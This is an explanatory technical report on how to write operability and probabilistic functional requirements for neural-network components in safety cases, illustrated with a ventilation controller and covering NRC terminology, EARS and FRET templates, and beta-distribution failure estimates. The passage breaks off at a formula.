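# Specifying Functional Requirements for Learned Components in Safety Cases for Cyber Systems

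## What is being specified, and for what kind of system?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write one to satisfy a regulator, a customer or their own management before the system goes into service. The argument depends on requirements, which are statements of what the system must do, precise enough to check. For hand-written software, most of these have been rules that link an input to an output. A learned component, whose behaviour comes from data, needs such rules too, but engineers must also state how often it may fail, and over which inputs. These statements about failure have no settled format, and the obvious terms for them already have other meanings in neighbouring fields.

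### The parts of a cyber system

A cyber system is a computer-based system that reads inputs, computes, and acts on equipment or networks. The term covers more than cybersecurity. Sensors turn physical conditions into signals, which communication paths carry to software. The software computes a response, and communication paths carry its commands to equipment that moves, starts or stops. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, gives collision avoidance in transport and the movement of control rods in a nuclear reactor as examples of such actions.

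His paper also supplies a small example that is worth keeping in view. Suppose a thermistor, which is a resistor whose resistance changes with temperature, sits in an equipment room. When the thermistor reads above 70, a controller must switch on the ventilation. (The paper gives no unit for the 70, and nothing here depends on one.)

A programmer could write this controller as a single line with a condition and an action. This would be rules-based software, in which people write the behaviour down explicitly, so anyone who can read the line can see the threshold. To build a learned component, developers instead collect past readings, label each with the correct fan command, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match the labels closely enough. The threshold of 70 is not written explicitly anywhere in the resulting network. The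 network may switch at 69.8, at 71, or at different points depending on its other inputs, and developers find out which mostly by running it.

The thermostat is a toy example, because its job does not need a neural network. A realistic learned controller might take in readings from dozens of sensors and start the fans before the room heats up. The toy example is useful because nobody can dispute the correct output for any given reading. Many learned components have tasks that are harder to specify. For example, no one can write down a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so engineers use a partial specification, which lists properties the component must have without fully defining correct behaviour.

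Some details of the example need fixing in advance:

- The condition concerns the reading and not the air. If the thermistor has drifted and reads 68 in a room at 73, a controller that leaves the fan off has done what it should, and the fault lies with the sensor.
- The controller can go wrong in two directions. It can leave the fan off above 70, which threatens the equipment, or run it below 70, which mostly wastes power.
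- The weights stay fixed after installation. Valiaveedu treats networks that go on adjusting themselves in service as a separate problem.

An engineer could also wire a plain thermostat alongside the network to take over when the reading approaches a safe limit. Using a simpler, trusted monitor that can take over from a complex component is called run-time assurance.

### What a requirement does in a safety case

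A safety case consists of claims, an argument, and evidence. A claim is a statement that someone wants others to accept, such as that the ventilation controller will not cause the equipment to overheat. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why together they support it. In this example, the smaller claims are that the reading reaches the controller, that the controller gives the right command, and that the fan starts when commanded. Evidence supports the smallest claims with material such as test logs, a code inspection, or the service record of that model of fan.

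Requirements connect the evidence to the claims. In an invented example, a test team puts 10,000 readings above 70 through the learned controller, and the fan command is correct 9,970 times. The log doesn't show whether thirty failures are acceptable. Somebody must decide before the test how many failures are tolerable and whether the test readings must resemble those the room will produce. Those decisions are the requirement. If the team makes them after seeing the log, it will be tempted to choose a limit that the controller already meets.

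Safety cases for systems with learned parts are already established practice in at least one industry. Under the automotive standard ANSI/UL 4600, as Valiaveedu describes it, developers justify an autonomous vehicle's design with a safety case, then monitor indicators while the vehicle is in service for departures from it.

### Operability and functionality

Anthony Valiaveedu is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and previously worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The programme page for *W16 The Future of Nuclear*, a 2024 NRC session on AI-enabled autonomy, lists him as a reactor systems engineer and data scientist in the accident analysis branch. He wrote the 2026 paper for PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment held in Pittsburgh that July. Its attendees practise probabilistic risk assessment (PRA),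 which combines the failure probabilities of components into the probability of an accident.

The paper is short and conceptual. It surveys current efforts in the automotive, nuclear, maritime and aerospace industries, proposes formats for writing requirements, and lists the places where faults can arise. It reports no experiments or failure data, and Valiaveedu says it draws on a longer work still to come. It is therefore a proposal from someone who knows how regulators think, and it carries less weight than a standard or a tested method.

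Valiaveedu's central distinction is between operability and functionality. Operability "provides a deterministic definition of safety". The engineer sets explicit thresholds, and the system either meets them or does not. He thinks this suits parts whose performance is predictable and well established, such as conventional software that has to execute within given parameters or a pipe that has to meet a design standard. Functionality provides a probabilistic definition. The engineer estimates the chance that the system completes a function and compares the result with an acceptable level of risk. This approach assumes that no system performs perfectly under every conceivable condition.

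The operational profile sets out the conditions, inputs and expected performance in normal and abnormal operation, and serves as the benchmark for operability. The functional profile sets out the tasks the system must accomplish, with metrics and acceptance criteria for success. Valiaveedu wants both profiles in the safety case. He criticizes reviewers for holding cyber systems to an operability standard alone, which he sees as a habit left over from when software was static and people could trace every step of it.

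The two are better understood as ways of stating what a component must do than as definitions of safety, and the rest of this report uses the terms that way. A controller can satisfy every rule on its list and still be dangerous because the list omits a hazard. A controller with a low probability of failure is also dangerous if the rare failure would destroy the building.

The word "probabilistic" can also mislead, because a trained network with fixed weights may give the same output every time it receives the same input. The probability in a functional requirement then comes from engineers' uncertainty about which inputs will arrive and which of them the network gets wrong.

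### The nuclear regulator's meaning of the same words

The nuclear industry already uses "operability" and "functionality" as a pair of terms, but with different meanings from the ones here. A US reactor operates under technical specifications, which are part of its licence. These include limiting conditions for operation, which the NRC's *operability guidance* describes as the lowest capability or performance of equipment that safe operation requires. If the plant does not meet one, the licensee must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit.

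The NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015) defines equipment covered by the technical specifications as operable when it can perform its specified safety function and the power, cooling, controls and other support it needs can perform their related functions. Equipment outside the technical specifications is functional when it can perform its function as set out in the current licensing basis, the whole body of requirements and commitments that apply to the plant. Both definitions are based on capability, and neither includes a probability. In an example from the same chapter, a station battery that falls short of the federal rule on total loss of alternating current is not necessarily inoperable, because the technical specifications may credit it with a different function.

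The NRC treats an item as either operable or inoperable, with no indeterminate state between the two, but the evidence for that decision can be a matter of degree. The 2015 chapter required a "reasonable expectation" that the item will work, which is well short of absolute assurance. An item could stay operable after its chance of failure had risen, as long as the rise did not erode confidence in that expectation.

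The NRC also keeps probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) out of the decision. According to its *Operability Determinations* (2019), the definition of operability assumes that the accident has happened and the equipment is needed, so a plant cannot excuse a doubtful pump because the accident is rare. This is a reason not to discount a functional requirement because the event is unlikely, but it leaves room for asking how likely the component is to fail once the event occurs. The probability of failure on demand measures that likelihood, and it also takes the demand as given. Even so, the NRC's definition includes no such figure, and equipment is judged either operable or not.

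In 2019 the NRC rewrote the manual chapter that had paired the two terms, removing "functionality" from the title and dropping the guidance on it. That edition was still in force on 28 August, according to an NRC contents list (2026). The remaining guidance on functionality is in an NRC inspection procedure, *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 1 July 2026. Plants normally assess functionality through other routine processes, such as the programme that tracks and corrects faults.

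The ventilation example shows how far the two vocabularies diverge. The NRC notes that other equipment may need a ventilation system to do its safety job in summer but may not need it in winter. In the NRC's sense, the fan could therefore be relevant to operability in July but not in January, with no change to the controller. In Valiaveedu's sense, the rule about 70 is an operability requirement all year. His paper does not cite the NRC's definitions, so a nuclear engineer unfamiliar with his usage could easily think the paper is about licence compliance.

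### Two more clashes, from software

In software engineering, a functional requirement is a statement of what the system shall do, such as accept a payment, print a receipt, or switch on a fan. Engineers list how fast or how reliably the system does it separately, usually as non-functional or quality requirements. A National Academies Press volume describes requirements in general as the main source for determining what the delivered software will do and how, with designers expected to deliver everything explicitly stated and nothing explicitly forbidden.

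"Switch on the ventilation when the reading exceeds 70" is a textbook functional requirement in that usage but an operability requirement in Valiaveedu's. A software engineer would see Valiaveedu's functionality requirement as a functional requirement with a reliability target attached. The two usages nearly swap the labels, so a project team that includes both a software engineer and a risk analyst could agree on a document while meaning different things by its headings.

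"Operational profile" causes the subtler trouble, because it has had a technical meaning for more than thirty years. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined it as a quantitative characterisation of how a system will be used. He wanted developers to focus their work and testing on the operations that would be used most, so that these would have been tested the most if a deadline cut testing short. His method starts with customers and users, then identifies the system's modes, and then builds a functional profile, which lists the functions that users need and how likely each is to be used. From this it derives the operational profile, which lists the operations that the finished software performs and how likely each of those is to be used.

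Both of Musa's profiles carry probabilities, and the functional profile is a step toward the operational one. Valiaveedu instead places the operational profile on the deterministic side and the functional profile on the probabilistic side. His usage shifts in the paper's conclusion, which describes functionality as performance "across operational profiles". That is closer to Musa's usage than to Valiaveedu's earlier definition.

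Musa's probabilities measure how often each type of operation occurs, while Valiaveedu's measure how often the system fails at it. A functional requirement needs both. A learned controller that is unreliable just above 70 and excellent everywhere else will do badly in a room that hovers around 71 all day and well in a room that jumps from 60 to 80 when a machine starts, even though the network is the same. Musa's (1999) slides on the method also make reliability depend on the environment, defining it as the probability that a system functions without failure for a specified time in a specified environment.

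The natural unit of use for a learned component is often the individual input rather than the operation, since the controller has only one operation and performs it on every reading. The University of Washington's *Operational profiles* slides come close to what is needed by defining the profile as a probability density over the whole input space, chosen to represent how inputs will arise during the software's lifetime. A plainer name for this is "input profile", a term that neither Musa nor Valiaveedu uses.

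### The terms as used from here on

| Term | Meaning from here on | Meaning to set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Operability requirement | A pass-or-fail rule stating which output must follow a given input | In US nuclear regulation, operability is the status of equipment under a plant's technical specifications |
| Functional requirement | A statement of how well, and with what probability of failure, a component must perform a function over a described range of inputs | In software engineering, a statement of what the system shall do, with no probability |
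| Input profile | A description of the inputs that a component will meet in use and how often each kind occurs | None; "operational profile" is the nearest older term, and its meaning varies by author |

An input profile also differs from an operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as weather, road type or plant state. The ODD for the equipment room might be thermistor readings from 40 to 110. The input profile describes how readings are distributed within that range, for example that nine in ten are below 70 and most of the rest are between 70 and 72.

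The operability requirement for the ventilation controller is that it switches on the ventilation whenever the thermistor reads above 70. A functional requirement for the same controller would specify the range of readings, refer to an input profile for them, and set a maximum probability that the controller leaves the ventilation off. Valiaveedu's paper includes a table for recording such probabilities by temperature band, but its cells are blank, so the maximum has no value yet.

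## Why is an input-output rule not enough for a learned component?

The usual way of checking an operability requirement relies on structure that hand-written code has and a neural network doesn't. Such rules are still useful, because engineers, operators and regulators can all read them, and a tester can tell from a log whether the component met them. Developers can also write them before any component exists.

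### Writing the rule down

Valiaveedu proposes a table with four columns for operability requirements and fills in one row with the ventilation example. Turned on its side, the row looks like this:

| Column | Entry for the ventilation example |
|---|---|
| Input | The temperature is above 70 |
| Sensor | The reading from thermistor A |
| Output | The temperature is below 70 |
| Equipment | The ventilation system, switched on |

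The row links a condition to the instrument that detects it, and a desired result to the equipment that produces it. Because the sensor is named, a tester knows which signal to feed in, and a maintenance engineer can see which rules a faulty thermistor would affect.

The row also has gaps that show up when someone tries to test it. The controller outputs a command to the fan, but the output column contains a room temperature, which also depends on the size of the fan and the heat from the equipment. On a hot day, the controller could start the fan at once and still miss the stated output. The row also has no time limit and doesn't cover a reading of exactly 70 or a thermistor that stops responding.

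Sentence templates help writers notice gaps like these. A widely known one comes from Rolls-Royce, where engineers were working on jet engine controllers with over 100,000 lines of code. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, presented it at a 2009 conference. Its general form is:

`<optional preconditions> <optional trigger> the <system name> shall <system response>`

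The trigger has no effect unless the preconditions already hold, and the system owes the response only when both are true. EARS has five patterns, shown here with invented sentences for the ventilation controller:

| Pattern | Keyword | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always in force | None | The controller shall record every reading. |
| Event-driven | When | When the reading rises above 70, the controller shall energize the ventilation. |
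| State-driven | While | While the reading is above 70, the controller shall keep the ventilation energized. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If, then | If the thermistor signal is lost, then the controller shall energize the ventilation. |
| Optional feature | Where | Where the room has a second fan, the controller shall test it weekly. |

The keywords change what counts as compliance. A controller that starts the fan at 70.1 and stops it a minute later, while the room is still hot, satisfies the "when" sentence but violates the "while" sentence. Requirements for handling unwanted behaviour have their own pattern because, in the Rolls-Royce team's experience, writers often leave them out.

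Mavin and colleagues used the templates to rewrite the part of an airworthiness document that covers engine control systems. They counted eight kinds of problem, such as ambiguity and vagueness, before and after the rewrite, and five kinds had disappeared. The same team wrote the templates, rewrote the text and counted the problems, so the result is better evidence that the templates are usable than of how much they help.

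NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) borrows from EARS and adds a translation into temporal logic, a mathematical notation for what must be true and when. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, 2020) describes a requirement as having six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing, and response. The scope names a mode of the system, and the response is an expression that is either true or false at any moment. In the paper's example, an aircraft's roll autopilot must always be engaged, with no other lateral mode active, while the system is in roll-hold mode.

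FRET shows the writer a diagram of each requirement and can simulate it, because a small change in wording can greatly change what the requirement means. If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", so a controller that started the fan three hours late would comply. "Always" can cause the opposite problem, because a condition in this version of FRET takes effect when it becomes true and applies for the rest of the scope. "If the reading is above 70, the controller shall always satisfy ventilation on" would therefore require the fan to keep running long after the room had cooled. The writer can avoid this by defining a "hot" mode and requiring ventilation throughout it. A NASA tutorial trains writers to catch such mistakes by asking during which part of the run an altitude-hold autopilot requirement applies and what triggers the response.

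Any requirement written in either template is true or false of a recorded run, and neither template has a field for an acceptable number of failures. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) counted 160 combinations of scope, condition and timing in the original FRET. They added a field for probability, which none of those combinations could express.

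### Checking the rule in ordinary code

In a hand-written controller, one line compares the reading with 70, and one branch switches on the fan. Every reading above 70 goes through that branch, so a tester can try a few of them instead of all. Testers call such a group of readings an equivalence class. They test some values from each class and some from either side of the boundary, where a programmer may have written "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than". For this controller, tests at 40, 69.9, 70, 70.1 and 110 would cover most of what needs checking.

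If the thermistor reports in steps of 0.1, five tests leave 696 of the 701 possible readings between 40 and 110 untried. A code reviewer covers the remaining readings by confirming that the comparison with 70 alone decides the command, and that no maintenance mode or forgotten special case for 85 overrides it. Without the review, the tests would show only that the controller works at the five readings tried.

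The same structure helps with repairs. If the test at 70 fails, an engineer can find the faulty line, correct it, and work out what else the correction might affect. All of this is harder in large programs, and reviewers miss things, but the method gives them evidence about how the program handles inputs they never tried.

### Where the method breaks down for a network

A neural network applies the same arithmetic to every reading. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple non-linear function, repeats these steps through several layers, and converts the final number into a command. No line of code compares the reading with 70, and no identifiable group of weights implements the rule. A reviewer therefore can't confirm that the network treats 70.1 and 85 the same way.

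Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, concluded that testers cannot apply equivalence classes and boundary values to such components. They also considered whether explanation tools could supply the missing structure. For example, LIME explains how a model reached an output under specific conditions, and CORELS learns a readable list of rules. They rated four such tools, including these two, against the main activities of safety-related software development, and no tool fully covered any activity. They based the ratings on their own judgement, without an experiment.

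The toy controller doesn't have this difficulty, because a tester can run all 701 readings. Three such sensors give about 344 million combinations, which is still feasible to test for a small, fast network. With twelve sensors, the number of combinations has 35 digits, which is far too many to test.

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, describes a case from the easier end of this range. A machine-learning agent controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a conventional controller was unsuitable. By his account, it worked perfectly once trained. He argues that engineers may be able to trust such a controller in a nuclear plant if they limit its inputs and outputs so that they can test it for its intended use. If it still failed, back-up safety systems would deal with the consequences. This is a good argument for keeping learned components small, but it offers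 little help with components that process camera images, each of which contains thousands or millions of pixel values.

Testers who can't try every input have to infer from the ones they tried how the component will behave on the rest. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) warn that neural networks are usually not robust on unseen inputs and that even a small change to an input can have an uncertain effect. They cite attacks that fool an image classifier by altering one pixel. They also note that training is a heuristic search, so a network can give wrong answers even on its training examples. Parts of their essay are speculative, but this point doesn't depend on them. For the ventilation network, correct commands at 71.2 and 71.4 do not prove a correct command at 71.3. With a single smooth input, a wrong command there would be unlikely, and developers can sometimes rule one out with a mathematical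 proof. Both reassurances weaken as the number of inputs grows.

A learned component is also harder to repair. An engineer who finds an error for the input 71.3 has no line of code to correct. She can add examples and retrain the network, but retraining adjusts weights that also affect other inputs. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that because developers can't trace the effects of retraining in detail, they must revalidate the whole system each time.

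Some errors are therefore likely to remain in any realistic learned component. Morikawa and Matsubara argue that outputs can be wrong even when developers follow a reliable process throughout, because the component generalizes from a finite set of examples. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) also consider remaining faults highly likely in components built from data.

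Suppose the only requirement is that the controller switch on the ventilation whenever the reading is above 70. If testers find one error, the controller has violated the requirement. Most alternatives would violate it too, so the rule can't distinguish a controller that fails once in ten readings from one that fails once in a million. If testers find no errors, they still haven't shown that the controller meets the requirement, because most possible inputs remain untested. The project must then either reject every candidate or claim compliance it can't demonstrate.

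Rejecting every candidate for a safety role that cannot meet its rule is correct for a single thermistor, since one line of code does the job better. The case for rejection is much weaker for recognizing pedestrians, where no one knows how to write the rules-based alternative. Rejection can also make the system less safe. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning added to guard against a small risk that people had previously accepted without one. Even if the warning often fails to sound, it may be safer than having no warning.

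A project that accepts some errors needs to state how many it can tolerate, on which inputs, and for how long. A pass-or-fail rule specifies none of this. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) show the problem in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, using a camera-based lane detector for highway driving. They began with an EARS sentence requiring the detector to pass the lane positions it had detected to the tracking software when lane markings were visible. They judged this insufficient for a learned component. A detector that placed every marking two metres from its true position would satisfy the literal wording, because it would still pass on the positions it had detected. Adding the word "correct" would not fix the sentence, because every camera measurement has some error and someone would still have to decide how much is acceptable.

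In driving, isolated errors may be tolerable but a sustained run can be hazardous, according to Shahbeigi and colleagues. Their system can carry markings forward from earlier detections for a short time, which covers a brief gap but not a long one. The risk also depends on location, since missing a pedestrian on the sidewalk may pose negligible risk, while missing one in the car's path could be catastrophic.

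The same questions apply to the thirty failures in the invented test of the ventilation controller. If the controller takes one reading a second, thirty scattered failures each delay the fan by about a second, while thirty in a row leave it off for half a minute. If the failures all happen at 70.1, the equipment is barely warmer than it should be, but at 100 it may already be taking damage. Under the operability requirement, all of these logs count equally as violations.

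### Is a frozen network non-deterministic?

Valiaveedu bases his case for functionality largely on a shift towards "non-deterministic" systems. A system is deterministic if the same input, from the same starting state, always produces the same output. His main example is a static deep neural network, which has many layers and fixed weights. He describes it as a non-linear function, which can be very hard to predict but still deterministic.

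One could then object that if a frozen network is just software, engineers should find its faults and remove them, and that a failure probability is an excuse for leaving them in. Kläs and colleagues state that a component built from data, like any other software, always gives the same output for a given input if it is in the same state. Bye writes that engineers can, to a certain extent, validate machine-learning algorithms to behave this way, and can therefore treat them in many ways as deterministic software. Kläs and colleagues explain that safety standards have traditionally set no probability targets for software because it fails systematically and not at random. A motor may burn out at an unpredictable moment, but a programming mistake produces the same failure whenever the same conditions return.

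The premise that software gives the same output for the same input is mostly right, but it needs some conditions. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) models software as a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, which requires excluding programs that read the system clock or use uninitialized variables. Because software can store information, the mapping also covers the whole history of inputs, so "the same input" means the same sequence of inputs from the same start.

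But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise, and software engineers had the same argument long ago about hand-written programs. In *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019), one contributor recalls that many experts thought probability had no role because human mistakes make software fail deterministically, while contractors insisted that their software did not fail. The reply was that most software has so many possible inputs and paths that engineers can treat failures as a random process.

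*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) bases the reply on the same two uncertainties that lie behind any functional requirement: which inputs trigger failures, and which inputs will arrive in use. A little notation keeps them apart. Call each occasion on which the component has to act a demand. Let p(x) be the probability that the next demand is x. Let w(x) be 1 if the component's response to x breaks the rule, and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure on demand is then the sum over all possible demands:

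PFD = Σ p(x) · w(x)

Nothing about w is random in a frozen network, because the weights settle it for every input. The chance comes from p.

Suppose the thirty failures in the invented test all came from three values, 70.1, 70.2 and 70.3, each of which appeared ten times among the 10,000 readings above 70. If the team runs the log again, the same thirty readings fail. In a room whose demands resemble the log, the probability of failure on demand is 30 in 10,000, or 0.003. In another room, where those three values make up 12% of demands, the same network's probability of failure on demand is 0.12.

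Before the test, the engineers don't know which readings the network fails on, so any estimate they make partly reflects their ignorance. Afterwards they know where this toy network fails, but they still don't know which reading will come next, so 0.003 still describes the chance that the network will fail on it. They could also fix the failures by adding a line of ordinary code for those three readings. With a dozen sensors, they would be unlikely to find every failing combination, and they would need a probability to describe the faults they had missed.

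Determinism makes things worse in one respect, because an error repeats for as long as the input stays the same. A room that stayed at 70.2 for an hour would have no ventilation for that hour, whereas a controller that failed at random with probability 0.003 would almost certainly start the fan at the next reading. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* assumes that software failures are independent of one another, which is a poor assumption when the temperature changes slowly. A functional requirement for this controller should therefore limit how long a failure lasts as well as how often failures occur.

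The reply applies to all software, so it alone doesn't show that learned components need special treatment. Learned components differ in how well engineers can find and remove their faults. Kläs and colleagues think a probability target is especially reasonable for components built from data because faults are more likely to remain in them, and because sophisticated techniques exist for estimating how often those faults will be triggered.

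They also argue from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, which already sets numerical targets for a complete safety function. The target is a failure rate if the function runs continuously and a failure probability if it acts on demand. Systematic faults add to the real failure rate whether or not the calculation includes them. For example, equipment in a room overheats whether a network fails to start the fan or the fan's motor has burnt out.

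Existing standards may still be an obstacle. In 2020, Morikawa and Matsubara believed that functional safety standards disallowed or strongly discouraged safety requirements that include probabilistic behaviour. If they were right, a team could write a sound functional requirement that its assessor had no basis for accepting.

Some components give different outputs for the same input. A language model usually chooses each piece of text at random from a weighted list, so the same question can get a different answer each time. For such a component, w(x) can take any value between 0 and 1, and a tester has to repeat each input many times to estimate it.

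Bye also treats language models separately, but his reason is hallucination, or producing false statements. He notes that being right 94% of the time might be good enough in some applications, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of "10E-6", presumably about one in a million. Hallucination is a separate problem from randomness, because a language model that always chooses the most probable continuation could still give the same false answer every time. Repeatable output makes a component easier to test, but it doesn't show that the output is correct.

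Components that go on learning in service pose a different problem again, because w itself changes and old test results may no longer apply.

### What the rule still settles

A learned component needs an operability requirement as well as a functional one. Much of a cyber system consists of connections and conventional code around the learned component, and pass-or-fail rules suit these well. The rules can specify which sensor supplies the reading, its unit and range, and what happens when the signal is lost. A mistake in these details can cause far more failures than the rate measured for the network would suggest. If the developers trained and tested the network on Fahrenheit readings and the installed thermistor reports Celsius, even an excellent test result is no guide to what will happen in the room.

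Rules also suit interlocks, which force or block an action under a fixed condition. Valiaveedu recommends using explicit interlocks together with input-output tables like his to help people map how the parts of an opaque system interact. For the equipment room, an interlock could be a relay that starts the fan at 80 whatever the network commands. The relay has one condition and one action, so an engineer can check its logic with a few tests and by inspecting the wiring. It can still stick, so it needs its own failure probability, but this is a familiar problem and there is a long record of data on it. With the relay in place, a network failure matters mainly between 70 and 80, so the team may be able to accept a higher failure rate for the network. Bye makes a similar point about plants with parallel systems, where the safety claim may rest on the traditional equipment instead of the AI.

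Some responses should have no tolerance for error. If an operator presses a manual start button, the fan should start, and there is no reason to send that command through a neural network. The team can write the response as an EARS sentence, implement it in ordinary code, and hold it to a pass-or-fail standard.

The operability requirement also defines failure, and a failure probability has no meaning without that definition. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) defines the reliability of a deterministic program using the program, a distribution over its inputs, and a property that each output either has or lacks. For the ventilation controller, the property is that the fan command is on when the reading is above 70, and this determines whether w is 0 or 1.

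Any vagueness in the rule makes the probability vague too. If the rule has no time limit, one tester may count a command delayed by five seconds as a success and another may count it as a failure, so they will calculate different probabilities from the same log. If the team takes the output from Valiaveedu's table literally, as a room temperature below 70, the probability will also reflect failures caused by undersized fans and unusually hot days. That may be the right probability for the whole ventilation system, but it is wrong for the network.

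In an example about a car that must stop at stop signs, Kläs and colleagues define a safety violation before they set a target for its probability, which must be below 0.002. The sign-recognition component commits a violation only if it reports no stop sign when there is one and gives no warning that it may be wrong. Reporting a sign that isn't there doesn't count, and neither does missing a sign but flagging the result as doubtful. A team that counted every wrong answer would get a different figure from the same network and images, and couldn't soundly compare it with that target.

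## How can failure probabilities be specified over ranges of input?

The same network can have different failure probabilities in different rooms, so engineers can divide the inputs into ranges, estimate a failure probability for each, and separately record how often inputs fall in each range. Valiaveedu proposes a table for the estimates, but the table needs several additions before it can serve as a requirement.

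### The columns of Valiaveedu's table

Valiaveedu heads his table "Failure Probability Collection". Apart from the input ranges, every cell is blank:

| Input feature | Operating cycles | α | β | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-72 | | | | |
| 72-75 | | | | |
| 75+ | | | | |

The first column divides the thermistor readings into ranges, so the controller can have one failure probability near its threshold and another well above it. Readings of exactly 72 and 75 each fall in two rows, and the last row has no upper limit. No row covers readings below 70, so the table can't show how often the controller runs the fan unnecessarily.

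"Operating cycles" is presumably the number of times the component has had to act in that range. Valiaveedu doesn't define a cycle, and the count depends on the definition. If the controller takes one reading a second, an hour at 71 is 3,600 readings but only one episode of overheating.

The parameters α and β define a beta distribution, which describes how uncertain the engineers are about the failure probability. Valiaveedu doesn't define "error factor", but in probabilistic risk assessment it is commonly the 95th percentile of the estimate divided by the median. An error factor of 2 then means the analysts see a 5% chance that the true value is more than twice the median.

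Nuclear risk analysts already use tables much like this one. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) compiles failure data for the NRC's risk models of US reactors. For air-operated valves that fail to open, it lists 50 failures in 165,942 demands, an α of 50.5, a β of about 166,000 and an error factor of 1.3. Its table also has columns for the number of failures, the mean and the dates of the data, which Valiaveedu's table does not have.

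Those valve demands came from 1,755 valves over fifteen years. A test team can run as many readings through a small network in an afternoon, and Valiaveedu argues that testing software in bulk may give better insights than reliability analysis of physical components. Bulk testing has this advantage only if the test inputs resemble those in service. Even for hardware, Ma and colleagues excluded test data from their figures for relief valves opening and reclosing, and used only actual demands, to better represent performance in the plant.

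Analysts can't use plant records to fill in Valiaveedu's table for software. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, examined 636 events from 1997 to 2023 that may have involved digital controls. Software played a part in 178 of them. The industry database doesn't record how often software ran or had to act, so analysts can count failures but don't know how many demands to divide them by.

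According to the same NRC report, engineers generally believe that nobody can quantify the probability of a systematic error, while risk analysts are willing to estimate it from data, models or expert judgement. Valiaveedu's table reflects the risk analysts' view.

### The beta distribution

After a test, an engineer still doesn't know the component's true failure probability, p, but some values have become more plausible than others. A beta distribution represents this as a curve over all values of p from 0 to 1. The height of the curve is proportional to:

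p^(α−1) · (1−p)^(β−1)

α is roughly a count of failures and β a count of successes. The mean is α/(α+β). The Beta(2, 8) and Beta(200, 800) distributions both have a mean of 0.2, but the second is much narrower because it represents a hundred times as much evidence.

The engineer starts with a prior distribution, which represents what she believes before the test. She then runs n independent tests and sees k failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of any particular sequence with k failures is p^k · (1−p)^(n−k). Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the prior curve by this expression, and the exponents simply add:

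Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + k, β + n − k)

She has to choose the prior. A common choice is Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a failure and half a success to the record. This is why 50 valve failures gave an α of 50.5. Ma and colleagues explain that the original version of their data set used a different prior, chosen to leave the results very uncertain so that individual plants could update them with their own records. The analysts later replaced it because it made the calculated frequency of core damage too uncertain.

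The update assumes that the tests are independent, but consecutive readings from one room are not. At one reading a second, 10,000 readings cover less than three hours. Testers should instead sample at random from the full variety of inputs that will occur in the range during use.

The update also assumes that one value of p applies throughout. When it doesn't, pooling the data can understate the uncertainty. For example, the same valves failed to close 27 times in the same 165,942 demands. Pooling these records, as the analysts did for failures to open, would have given an error factor of about 1.3. They instead used a method that allows for differences between plants, which gave an error factor of 6.4. A developer who pools tests from many equipment rooms could likewise be far too confident about how the controller will perform in any one of them.

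### Filling in the table

The following figures are invented. Suppose the network reads a few other sensors as well as the thermistor, so the same thermistor reading can lead to the right command in one test and the wrong command in another. The test team runs 10,000 independent tests in each range. The controller fails to switch on the fan 12 times in the lowest range, 3 times in the middle one and never in the highest. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the completed table is:

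| Thermistor reading | Tests | Failures | α | β | Mean | 95th percentile | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70, up to 72 | 10,000 | 12 | 12.5 | 9,988.5 | 0.00125 | 0.00188 | 1.5 |
| Above 72, up to 75 | 10,000 | 3 | 3.5 | 9,997.5 | 0.00035 | 0.00070 | 2.2 |
| Above 75 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 10,000.5 | 0.00005 | 0.00019 | 8.4 |

A spreadsheet will give the percentiles, but a reader can also check them by hand using an approximation from a draft NRC handbook (2002), which applies when β is much larger than α. If c is the chi-squared value for the chosen percentile with 2α degrees of freedom, found in most statistics textbooks, the beta percentile is about c/(2β + c). For the middle range, 2α is 7, and the chi-squared values are 14.07 at the 95th percentile and 6.35 at the median. Dividing the first by the second gives an error factor of about 2.2.

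β almost cancels out in that division, so the error factor depends almost entirely on the number of failures. Ma and colleagues list one kind of relief valve that never failed to close in 65 demands and another that never failed to close in 3,548. The valves' error factors are 8.3 and 8.4, although their estimated failure probabilities are 0.0076 and 0.00014. A large error factor therefore doesn't mean that a component is bad. In the invented table, the highest range has the largest error factor and the lowest failure probability.

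The estimate for the highest range is above zero because the prior contributed half a failure. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), would double it to 0.0001. In the lowest range, which had 12 failures, the same change would raise the estimate by only 4%. The choice of prior affects the estimate most in the ranges where failures are rarest, and a failure in those ranges may do the most damage.

### One network in two rooms

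To get a failure probability for a particular room, engineers multiply the estimate for each range by that range's share of the demands and add the results:

PFD = Σ (share of demands in the range) × (failure probability in the range)

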